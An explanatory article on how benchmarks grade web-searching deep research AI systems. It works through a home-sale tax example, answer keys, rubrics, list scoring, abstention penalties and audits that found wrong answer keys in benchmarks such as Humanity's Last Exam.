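# Grading expert answers from AI systems that search the web: how a correct answer is told from a plausible one

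## Why a wrong answer with sources can look right

A deep research system is an AI system that searches the web repeatedly, reads pages and writes an answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Professionals now ask these systems questions about law, medicine, finance and scholarship, and often get several pages of confident prose with links. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones read much like the right ones. Researchers use benchmarks to tell them apart. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a method for marking the answers. Researchers disagree about what that method should be, for reasons that stem from how these systems produce their text.

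Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce an AI system's web research to three actions. The system can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. It can also open one of those addresses and read the text of the page, or it can stop. A language model chooses each action based on the history of the session, so a statute number found on the third page can become the fourth query. After stopping, the model writes its report from the pages it has collected. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for research, summarizes the loop in five steps: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize.

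A lot can go wrong in that loop without showing in the finished text. Yu and colleagues classified the errors they found in step-by-step logs. A system may rely on search snippets without opening the page, or stop before it has the evidence the question requires. When two sources disagree, it may rely on whichever came up first, and when the evidence runs out, it may fill the gap with what the model remembers from training. A sentence written from memory looks the same to the reader as one based on a source, and it may even carry a link.

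Links can make people trust an answer more even when they are irrelevant, and few people click on them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online in March 2024, who each asked ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences and showed with no links, one link or five. For some participants, the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without, even when the links were random, though they trusted random links less than relevant ones. Five links earned no more trust than one. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links, a little under 10%.

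The researchers' software ran a Google search on each finished answer and attached the top results, so the extra trust rested on pages that ChatGPT had not used, even when the links were relevant. The participants had little at stake and only three sentences to read. A lawyer with a filing due might well check more, but would also have much more to check in a report with forty links.

### From a letter to a report

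In a multiple-choice test, a program can mark thousands of replies in a second because it only has to compare each letter with a key. Short factual questions are nearly as easy to grade. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) contrasts search questions, which a program can mark by exact match, with research questions, whose answers are hard to check that way. A report may make a hundred claims, most of them true. Two good tax advisers would write different memos for the same client, and a grader has to accept both. Web pages also change in ways that testers can't control, which *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that aims at repeatable tests, names as a basic difficulty. A system that searches in June may read a different page from the one the question's author read in January.

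The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, has measured how much the form of the question matters. The American Public Power Association reported that EPRI released its first results in December 2025, drawn from a pool of more than 2,100 questions by 94 experts on 35 topics. EPRI tested every model three times in each of three phases: multiple choice from the model's own knowledge, the same questions with web search, and then open-ended questions that called for a short written answer.

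In EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides, all four models scored 88% on multiple choice with web search switched on, which raised scores by at most 4 points. Their scores differed on the open-ended questions, where GPT-5 scored 67%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 63% and Grok 4 52%. EPRI put the average drop from multiple choice to open-ended questions at 27 points. On expert-level questions, the top models scored between 46% and 71%.

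EPRI argues that multiple-choice scores overstate real-world performance. That is probably right, since a list of options helps a model with partial knowledge of the answer, and guesses are sometimes correct. But the 27-point gap isn't a precise measure of that overstatement. EPRI (2026) describes the open-ended set as a subset of the questions, so the two scores may not cover the same ground. According to EPRI Journal's *What EPRI's new domain-specific benchmark reveals about LLM reliability*, software graded the open-ended answers, with expert review as an option, and a grader that was too strict or missed correct answers would widen the gap. The models tested are also at least a generation old, though EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, a page that EPRI updates as it tests new models, still lists open-ended questions as harder. The open-ended answers were also short, unlike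 deep research reports, which run to pages.

### Anna's condo

Anna wants to sell the condo she moved out of in August 2024. She asks an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps on its own, whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly concludes that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it doesn't mention that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027.

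The case comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work. Surge AI reported that one model, Astra, missed the deadline in all five of its attempts, while another, Opus, found it in all five. Agents in the benchmark work from a client's records, but anybody might type the same question into a deep research system.

The rule is easy to check in the IRS's *Publication 523*, the US tax authority's guide to selling a home. To exclude the profit from taxable income, a seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least 24 months of the five years before the closing. The months need not be consecutive. Anna has a deadline because the five-year window moves with the closing date, so each month she waits removes a month of her residence from the start of the window. The table assumes that she lived there continuously from before November 2021 until August 31, 2024.

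| Closing date | Window opens | Months of residence in the window | Does she qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2026 | November 1, 2021 | 34 | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | February 1, 2022 | 31 | Yes |
| August 31, 2027 | September 1, 2022 | 24 | Yes, just |
| September 30, 2027 | October 1, 2022 | 23 | No |

The IRS's *Sale of residence* counts months the same way for an owner named Amy, who lived in her house for 16 months, rented it out for 22 and moved back in for another 22 before selling. She lived there for 38 months in total, so she qualifies. Under the IRS's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*, however, members of the armed forces on extended duty can suspend the five-year period for up to ten years, and some sellers who fail the test can still exclude part of the profit. A careful answer to Anna would give the August deadline as the usual rule and ask whether any exception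 applies to her.

A correct answer about the dollar limit can become outdated. FitzGerald (2026), in *The $500,000 Home-Sale Exclusion Has Not Moved Since 1997*, confirmed in December 2026 that the limit for couples still stood. But a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Middle Class Home Tax Elimination Act* (2026), would remove the dollar limits. If it became law, "up to $250,000" would become wrong, and a grader with an old answer key would mark down a system that correctly reported the change.

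The agent correctly answered Anna's question about two dates but didn't mention the deadline. Surge AI counts that as a fault because it holds that a good adviser raises what matters, whether or not the client has thought to ask. The omission could matter a great deal to Anna. If the January buyer backs out and she relists in the spring, a closing in the fall of 2027 could put the whole profit back into her taxable income, and nothing in the agent's answer would have warned her. Still, Surge AI is applying a professional standard, not a fact that anyone can look up, and somebody has to decide that it applies. Surge AI also sells evaluation services and chose this case, out of 50 assignments, to open its announcement. Although the case illustrates this kind of error well, it is weak evidence of how common the error is.

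### Four faults

If an agent tells Anna that January 2027 is too late, a grader with the IRS page open can find out in about a minute that the answer is false.

Now suppose the agent tells Anna that both dates qualify, and links to a page about mortgage interest. The statement is true, but the linked page doesn't support it. Anna can't tell the answer from a lucky guess unless she finds the rule herself, and then the agent has saved her little work. A grader who knows tax law may accept the answer because it is correct, while a grader who only compares claims with links will reject it.

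The answer that Surge AI describes was incomplete because it left out the deadline. Every sentence in such an answer can be true and every link sound, so checking it line by line won't reveal the problem. To notice the omission, the grader has to know beforehand that the answer should include the deadline.

An answer can also be right by luck. An agent might misread the rule and think two years of ownership is enough, even if the owner never lived in the home. It would still tell Anna that both dates qualify, but it would give the same answer to a landlord who had never lived there, and that would be an expensive mistake. Yu and colleagues object to scoring final answers alone because a correct response need not come from valid reasoning. Checking the answer on Anna's two dates can't expose the misreading, but reading the agent's log might, and asking about a December 2027 closing would.

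The faults also overlap. The lucky agent's answer would be incomplete because the rule, as the agent misread it, creates no August deadline to report. An agent that knew the rule but didn't think to mention the deadline would leave the same gap, and the two cases are hard to tell apart from the text alone.

### What graders work with

The simplest tool is a reference answer, which the question's author considers correct and against which other answers are marked. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes QuestBench, a benchmark that scores each response from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference answer. In Anna's case, the incomplete reply would pass if the reference answer read "both dates qualify", but would be caught if it included August 2027.

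A rubric is a list of criteria written for one question, often with weights, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *LifeSearch* (2026) traces a general move toward rubrics as systems have come to write longer reports. Anna's rubric might have one criterion for the October date, one for January and one for the deadline. Surge AI passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so an agent can miss one criterion out of 20 but none out of 19. The best model on the tax benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, but its failed attempts may still have met most of the criteria.

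An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's answer, can apply the rubric. It costs much less than an expert's time, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, found that most existing methods for grading long reports rely on one. The survey also describes reliable evaluation of these reports as an open problem.

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers usually compare its marks with a person's. Raw agreement flatters. Suppose that two graders mark the same 100 criteria, that each passes 80, and that they give the same verdict on 80. Two graders who each passed 80% at random, without reading a word, would both choose "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the criteria and both choose "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone gives agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement that remains after subtracting chance, as a share of the most that could remain:

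(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so 0.375 is much less impressive than 80%. Both graders pass the same 70 criteria and fail the same 10, but each grader fails 20 in total, and the other passes half of those. Since graders are there to find faults, this disagreement matters more than their easy agreement on the 70 criteria that both pass.

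Macro-F1 treats one grader's marks as correct and scores the other grader against them. The second grader gets a separate F1 score for each verdict, which combines the share of its marks of that kind that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. Here the scores are 0.875 for "met" and 0.5 for "not met", which average to about 0.69.

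There are four main views on how to grade an answer like Anna's, and most benchmarks combine several of them. One is that benchmarks should ask only questions with checkable answers, so that marking needs as little judgment as possible. Another is that experts should list what a good answer must contain, and graders should score the text against that list. A third is that graders should check each claim against its source. The fourth is that a qualified person has to judge the whole answer, including anything the experts didn't think to list.

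## First view: ask only questions that have a checkable answer

If Anna asks which closing date is better for her taxes, a grader has to know the tax rule and decide what a good adviser would mention. If the question is instead the last month in which she can close and still meet the residence requirement, the grader only has to compare the reply with "August 2027". This still takes judgment, but the question's author exercises it beforehand, with time to look up the rule and ask a colleague.

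The main attraction of this approach is that answers get no credit for good prose. If a question asks for a month, the grade depends only on whether the month is right, so a ten-page report with forty links can fail where a single line passes. Every system faces the same standard, and software can apply it at little expense. Anyone who disputes a one-line answer key can point to exactly what is wrong with it, which is much harder with an expert's overall impression of a report.

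Checkable questions can still be hard, because an answer that takes an hour to find may take only a second to compare with the correct one. BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions for systems that browse the web, relies on that difference. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowseComp's questions as expert-level and resistant to simple retrieval, each with a single answer so that scoring stays objective.

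### How QuestBench makes a question

QuestBench applies the idea to fields where many people doubt it can work, such as literature, law and history. In a course at Peking University, 85 undergraduates wrote questions from their own disciplines. The finished benchmark, from May 2026, has 256 questions in 14 fields. The questions and answers are in Chinese, and half the answers are no longer than 11 characters.

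*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* sets five requirements for a question:

1. It must need specialist knowledge that an educated outsider lacks.
2. Its answer must be public but sit in a specialist source, such as an archive or an academic book.
3. It must have one correct answer or a closed set of them, with documented sources and clear rules for marking.
4. Its author must record how a simple question grew into the final one and what each added step contributes.
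5. It must pass tests for shortcuts, which are ways to the right answer that avoid the research the author meant to test.

The third requirement turns grading into comparison. The author has to write down how many points each part of the answer earns and how to treat alternative phrasings and extra items.

One question starts from a passage in a book on Spanish visual culture. The system must identify the book, find the scholar it is dedicated to, and name the film that this scholar analyzes in Chapter 4 of a 2002 book. Identifying the first book and the scholar earns 40 points, naming the director, Iván Zulueta, earns 30, and naming the film, *Arrebato*, earns another 30. The pass mark for every question is 60. Most of the attempts the researchers describe identified the scholar but named the wrong film, so they scored 40 and failed.

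Grading by points can also pass a wrong answer. Another question requires the system to identify *The Little Prince*, then give the most frequent word in Chapter 6 of the common Italian version and the number of times it occurs. Identifying the book is worth 45 points, the word *il* 25, and the count of 8 the remaining 30. A system that gets the book and the word right but miscounts scores 70 and passes.

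Before a question enters the benchmark, a screening removes those that are ambiguous, depend on paywalled pages or are easy for a baseline system. Each remaining question then goes through three rounds of review, each with two reviewers working independently. In the first round, they look for authoritative sources that confirm the reference answer and check that no other answer is correct. In the second, they grade sample responses to see whether the criteria give consistent scores. If the criteria are unclear, the author revises them and the question returns to the first round. In the third, they test for shortcuts. When reviewers disagree, the question goes back to its author, and the team drops it if a revision doesn't resolve the disagreement.

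Software marks the answers that need only an exact match, and specialists mark the rest. Two annotators who independently scored the second group reached a kappa of 0.92. That is very high, as it should be with such specific rules, but it doesn't show that the answer key is correct, because two annotators using the same wrong key would agree just as well.

### What the scores can bear

GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate on QuestBench, 57.58%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest, 7.81%. GPT-5.5's rate can't come from one run on each of 256 questions, since 147 passes would give 57.42% and 148 would give 57.81%. The smallest set of questions that gives 57.58% is 33, with 19 passes. GLM 5.1's pass rate of 35.14% matches 13 passes out of 37. It exceeded 50 searches and page visits in 45.95% of its runs, which matches 17 out of 37.

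The evaluation appendix lists one run per question for each of the nine newer systems but doesn't give the number of questions. Only the four older systems have pass rates that are all consistent with the full set of 256 questions. If GPT-5.5 did answer only 33 questions, its score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points, and its lead of under 5 points over Claude Opus 4.7 is very little evidence that it performs better. It is also unclear whether the newer systems faced questions as hard as the older ones did.

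The researchers also had an annotator read the search log and final answer for each of the 1,457 failed responses from the four older systems and assign each response to one category.

| Failure | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: did not find the relevant information | 478 | 32.8% |
| Unsupported inference: filled a gap in the evidence with a plausible answer | 362 | 24.8% |
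| Incomplete or off-target answer | 250 | 17.2% |
| Timeout or empty answer | 139 | 9.5% |
| Entity confusion: mixed up similar documents, people or works | 135 | 9.3% |
| Misunderstood question | 77 | 5.3% |
| Error of calculation or rule | 16 | 1.1% |

These numbers don't match the pass rates. At the published rates, three runs of Kimi K2.5 and one run of each other system on 256 questions would leave about 1,251 failures, about 200 fewer than the annotator classified. The shares are therefore more reliable as a rough ranking of the types of failure than as exact proportions.

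A system that never finds the archive has failed by any standard. In the 250 incomplete or off-target answers, however, the systems found useful material but didn't give the exact name, number or legal term in the answer key. Whether those answers are errors depends partly on what the author chose to accept as correct.

### Where the line runs

That line is the answer boundary, the rule that fixes which answers count as correct. It sets what an answer must contain, which variants a grader accepts, and the date and scope the answer applies to. Authors may not notice that they left part of it open until somebody gives a sensible answer they didn't expect.

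Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) give an example of revising an ambiguous question in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual knowledge. The question originally asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, the rule that limits which losses a party can claim. Many cases have addressed it, so the revised version asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. They removed another ambiguous question, about how much copper a mine would produce at a given price.

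A complete boundary has eight parts, although few questions need all of them.

| Part | What the author must decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Which thing the answer must identify | The memo on a first meeting, or on a later one between the same people |
| Form | Unit, precision and format | 24.8, or a rounded 25 |
| Accepted variants | Which other names or wordings count | A country's English name or its local one |
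| As-of date | The date on which the answer must be true | A tax limit today, or after Congress changes it |
| Jurisdiction | Whose rules apply | US federal tax or a state's own tax |
| Completeness | Whether part of a list earns anything | Nine of ten qualifying countries |
| Extra wrong items | What a false addition costs | Pluto in a list of the planets |
| Abstaining | What "I could not establish this" earns | The same as a wrong answer, or more |

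Question writers easily forget to include an as-of date, because the date seems obvious when they write the question. Gupta and colleagues required every question in DeepSearchQA to name a date or rely on a fixed source, such as the 2020 census.

### A crime with two names

One QuestBench question describes a civil-law institution that turns a relationship among three parties into one among four or more, and asks which crime in China's Criminal Code has the same article number. The institution is sub-agency, in which an agent appoints another agent. Article 169 of the Civil Code covers it, so the answer is the crime in Article 169 of the Criminal Code. QuestBench's answer key lists this crime as the sale of state-owned assets, or their conversion into shares, at a low price for personal gain. An answer earns 100 points if it matches the name in the key character by character, and otherwise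 none.

Seed-1.8 Pro found the right institution and article, but named the offence as one involving "company or enterprise assets" instead of state-owned assets. Kimi K2.5 did the same in one of its three runs. Both answers scored zero. Yet *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* itself reports that Amendment XII widened the offence in 2024 and changed its official name to the one these systems gave. QuestBench appeared two years after the amendment.

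The researchers treat the case as a test of whether a system can track versions of a law. It would be one if the question told the system which version to use. As they print it, in translation, the question has no date, and a lawyer who got it from a client in 2026 would answer with the law in force. On that reading, the key is out of date and the "updated" name is correct. The same responses would score very differently under other boundaries:

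| Which name counts | Kimi K2.5, mean of three runs | Seed-1.8 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The old name only, as in QuestBench's key | 67 | 0 |
| The name in force in May 2026 only | 33 | 100 |
| Either name | 100 | 100 |

The other two systems get zero in every row because Seed-2 Pro named a bribery offence and DeepSeek-V3.2 returned nothing. Adding "as the Code stood in January 2024" to the question would make the existing answer key fair, while adding "as of May 2026" would reverse the order of the two systems in the table. An author who cared only whether a system could find the offence might accept both names.

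An evidence specification would probably have exposed the problem. It identifies the source, version and passage that would verify the answer. An author who has to write "Criminal Code, text in force before the 2024 amendment" beside the answer key is likely to notice that the question needs to specify the same text.

### Document 64 or Document 80

Another QuestBench question asks for the number of a memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of diplomatic documents. In the memorandum, the ABC reporter John Scali told the State Department about his meeting with the KGB officer Aleksandr Fomin on October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The question names the volume. "Document 64" earns 100 points and any other number earns zero.

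The four older systems failed in all six of their combined attempts. Three attempts ended at Document 80, two at Document 195 and one at Document 85. The researchers say that Document 64 records the restaurant meeting, while 80 and 195 record later exchanges. If so, this is a good question, because a historian who cited the wrong memorandum would have made an error that a reader of a fluent report would be unlikely to catch.

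But there is some reason to doubt the key. Seed-1.8 Pro gave the title of Document 80 as a memorandum from Scali to the director of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which is the kind of document the question describes. Scali may well have written more than one, so the title alone doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Comparing Documents 64 and 80 would settle it, and an evidence specification that quoted the sentence about the restaurant would have made that easy. Without that check, we can't tell whether the six zeros reflect failed searches or a wrong number in the key.

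### Lists, and what a false addition costs

Many professional questions call for a complete list of answers. A compliance officer may need every supplier on a sanctions list, and finding only one is not much use. Many of the 900 questions in DeepSearchQA are of this type. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

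To check the answer keys, three reviewers researched the questions without seeing their authors' answers. The team then compared the results, traced each discrepancy to the key, the reviewer or the question, and removed questions that proved ambiguous. This is a stronger test than asking reviewers to confirm an answer they can see.

Gupta and colleagues score a list with two quantities. Precision is the share of the submitted items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the system submitted. F1 combines them:

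F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the answer key contains ten countries. A system that submits eight of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. A system that submits all ten plus five wrong ones has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67, so its F1 is 0.80. If a system pads its list to thirty names to make sure it includes all ten, its F1 drops to 0.50.

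*TaxoBench* (2026) shows why the penalty for padding matters. It tests whether deep research systems can find the papers that experts cited on a topic. The best of the first seven systems found 21% of them, with an F1 of 24% (F1 also penalizes listing papers the experts didn't cite). In a later test with a neutral description of the topic, three newer systems found up to 25%, mainly by listing more papers, but none had an F1 above 20%. A score based on recall alone would have rewarded the longer lists. The experts' citations are a debatable answer key, since an expert may leave out a relevant paper.

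F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but few professions weigh them equally. The compliance officer would probably prefer the system with all ten names and five false alarms, because a colleague can clear a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed supplier may lead to a fine. A journalist about to publish the list would prefer the system with eight names and no false alarms.

Gupta and colleagues also report how often a system submits exactly the right set of answers. The Gemini Deep Research Agent had an F1 of 81.90% but was fully correct on only 66.09% of the questions. On about 10% it found every correct item but added something wrong, on another 10% it found nothing correct, and on the remaining 14% it found only some of the correct items. The choice of measure can also change how systems rank. GPT-5 was fully correct slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro (59% against 57%)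 but had a lower F1 (73% against 77%). The difference in how often they were fully correct is within the margin of error, so the change in ranking may not be real.

Even with an answer key, grading requires some judgment. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether each submitted item means the same as an item in the key. This is a much smaller judgment than marking a report, but the model still decides which variants of an answer to accept.

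### When "I don't know" is the better answer

QuestBench gave zero to both DeepSeek-V3.2's empty reply to the criminal-law question and Seed-2 Pro's wrong answer, which named a bribery offence. Under such a rule, a system that has run out of evidence loses nothing by guessing. A lawyer would much prefer the empty reply, because a wrong offence can end up in a filing.

AA-Omniscience, by Jackson and colleagues, tests whether models can recall short facts in fields such as law, health and business without search. A grading model puts each answer into one of four classes. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without a source counts as not attempted. The Omniscience Index gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect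 one and 0 for one that is partially correct or not attempted, then divides the total by the number of questions and multiplies by 100.

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and no answer scores zero. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, guessing scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. Under plain accuracy, even a guess with a 5% chance of success raises the expected score. Changing the penalty moves the threshold. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when *q* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*), so with a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. That threshold may be closer to what a doctor wants from a statement about a dose.

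Two invented systems that each face 100 questions show the effect:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | −10 |
| Answers when fairly sure | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 30 |

Real models differ in the same way. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 68%, but an index of only 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54. It answered wrongly on only 11% of the questions it didn't get fully right, which implies that it got roughly 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Someone who can't check the answers would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

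Oddly, a model that refuses every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test, with an index score of zero. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, also gives some credit for refusing in its overall ranking of models, where it scores the benchmark differently. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that ranking counts accuracy and the avoidance of wrong answers separately, with twice the weight on accuracy. A model that refused every question would get nothing for accuracy but full marks for avoiding wrong answers, which is a third of what the test can contribute. None of these scores measures web research, but the same rule could apply to a deep research system that has searched and found nothing firm.

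### When the key is wrong

All these methods assume that the reference answer is right, but audits have found many wrong ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected very hard academic questions with short, checkable answers. Contributors had to show that leading models failed their questions, but reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

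FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for literature research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms and which may not be a gas. Scale AI, one of the exam's organizers, later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and put expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Part of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how they counted.

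In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 as released, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the author's explanation, which isn't used in scoring, so the share of bad keys is lower than the three-quarters of questions that were revised or left uncertain. But some keys were plainly wrong. One question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the drafted words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The key put the rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between computer chips' operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

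After the revision, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and most gained 7 to 10 points on the whole exam. Some of that gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help find errors and propose repairs, which may have biased the corrections toward what models tend to answer. But no model in their table overtook another on the full exam.

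Hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answer keys because of how their questions are selected. If a benchmark keeps only questions that models fail, a question with a wrong key is more likely to be kept, since even a correct answer counts as a failure. QuestBench's screening has the same weakness, though its reviewers do check the answers. Zhai and colleagues instead treated extreme disagreement between models and the key as a reason to recheck the question. The Scali question, on which three of four systems chose Document 80 at least once, would be a good candidate for rechecking.

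A correct answer key doesn't help if the program that compares answers with it is faulty. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask systems to apply written rules to cases. In one set of 96 tax questions from LegalBench, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the amount. It read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected the answer, although the key was $259,487. When Xiao and Cai fixed the program and rescored the same responses, the acceptance rate rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

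Another tax benchmark, RuleArena, had errors in its answer keys. On one line of the form, the taxpayer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result. In one case, the program that produced the keys carried −1,090 forward instead and arrived at a refund of $387. With the required zero, the taxpayer owes $703. Applying the rule changed 27 of 300 keys. Xiao and Cai also found grading errors that favored the systems. In a budgeting task, systems got full credit for telling managers the opposite of the correct decision, as long as their replies contained the right totals.

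Xiao and Cai chose their nine benchmarks and many of their examples deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common such errors are. But it does support the best reply to this objection, that people can find and repair errors in a short key. Testers can rescore the stored responses if only the key or the scoring program was wrong, but they need new responses if the question was wrong. Artificial Analysis has moved the original Humanity's Last Exam to its list of legacy tests and now uses a refined set of 1,000 questions.

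The reply is weaker in the fields where professionals most need it. Among the questions they did not confirm at once, Zhai and colleagues could usually determine whether a mathematics answer key was right or wrong, but about two-thirds to three-quarters of the keys in engineering, the humanities and social science remained uncertain. The team limited its repairs to mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computing, so this difference partly reflects its own expertise. It may also mean that a single correct answer is harder to establish in the other fields.

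### What a short answer leaves out

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their exam tests structured academic problems rather than open-ended research. A client who asks a lawyer whether to settle wants to know the law, but also how strong the evidence is, what a trial would cost and what could go wrong. Good lawyers may disagree about what to advise, so an exam limited to questions with one correct answer has to leave that advice out.

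Requiring a single answer can also lead question writers to produce puzzles. Few scholars need to know the most frequent word in one chapter of an Italian translation, and few lawyers look for a crime because its article number matches that of a rule on agency. QuestBench requires questions that resemble professional work. The search for Scali's memorandum does, but the other two questions mainly combine steps that make the answer hard to find and easy to mark.

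Supporters can reply that a short question doesn't have to represent the whole job. A system that can't identify the right memorandum or the law in force is unlikely to do well on a long memo that depends on them. Failure on a well-made question is therefore much more informative than success. Gupta and colleagues also accept that a score based only on the final answer can't separate sound research from a lucky guess. An answer can also be correct even if the linked page doesn't support it.

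Authors can break some advice into checkable parts. For Anna, they could ask whether each closing date qualifies, how many months of residence she would have, and the latest date she can close. But the last question reveals that there is a deadline, and the agent in Surge AI's example failed because it didn't raise the deadline unprompted. Asking for "every date that matters to Anna" would avoid the hint, but no public source lists those dates, so a tax expert would have to decide which ones to include.

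## Second view: let experts list what a good answer must contain

A tax expert can write down which dates matter to Anna before any system answers her. Good advisers may word their memos differently, but all would tell her that October and January qualify, and a careful one would add the August 2027 deadline. A grader with a list of these points can mark any of the memos without using one as the model answer.

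*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research requests often have no single correct answer, and that a short answer key can't capture the work of combining many sources. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, also says that most real research tasks call for open-ended analysis. But even when no single answer is correct, an expert can usually say what any good answer must include.

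A list also splits grading into smaller judgments. Deciding whether an answer is good advice is hard even for a tax lawyer, but checking whether it gives August 2027 as the deadline is easy. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), software for grading with rubrics, has the judge mark each criterion separately so that a good impression of one part doesn't raise the marks for the rest. Developers also learn which criteria their system fails, and some use the marks to train it.

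### How a rubric becomes a score

Sharma and colleagues had three people work on each rubric. The first wrote a question and a draft list of criteria, and revised both until the second approved them. The third reviewed the result independently and made any last changes. The whole benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work, a little over an hour for each of its 2,593 criteria.

Some criteria cover what the question asks for, and others cover what a well-informed reader would expect even if the question doesn't ask for it. For a question about a medical treatment, for example, a criterion might require the report to mention side effects. The rest cover how well the report combines its sources, supports its claims, follows instructions and communicates its findings.

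Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, because an answer without them is fundamentally flawed. Those weighted 1 to 3 are optional and separate a strong answer from an adequate one. Negative weights are for faults such as false statements and digressions. Weights of −4 and −5 are for faults that make the answer harmful or destroy its reasoning.

The score is a weighted share:

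score = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ max(*wᵢ*, 0)

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of a criterion, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if not. A report "meets" a negative criterion by committing the fault, so the numerator is the points earned minus the penalties. The denominator includes only positive weights, so a report that meets every requirement and commits no fault scores 1. Sharma and colleagues also allow half credit for a criterion that a report partly meets.

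### Seven out of ten

For Anna's question, an expert might award up to 10 points: 5 for saying that both dates qualify, 3 for giving the August 2027 deadline, and 2 for citing the IRS. The expert might also take off 4 points for stating a false rule.

| Answer | Both dates (5) | Deadline (3) | IRS cited (2) | False rule (−4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
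| Plausible, but omits the deadline | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 70% |
| Complete, but says she must buy another home | 5 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 60% |
| Right by luck: thinks ownership alone is enough | 5 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 30% |
| Misreads the rule and says January is too late | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −20% |

The plausible answer gets 70%, although it could cost Anna the whole tax break. If the expert makes the deadline mandatory and fails any answer that omits it, the other 7 points no longer help. The formula alone deducts only the weight of the missed criterion, even if that criterion is mandatory. The average can also hide which kind of criterion a system missed. Sharma and colleagues warn that a score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish.

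The expert could instead give the deadline more weight. With a weight of *w*, the plausible answer scores 7 / (7 + *w*). To fail it at a pass mark of 60%, *w* must be above 4.67, so in whole points the deadline has to be worth at least 5. At a pass mark of 70%, 4 points are enough, and at 80% the original 3 are enough. So at a pass mark of 70%, whether this answer passes depends on a choice between 3 points and 4 that may seem trivial to the person writing the rubric.

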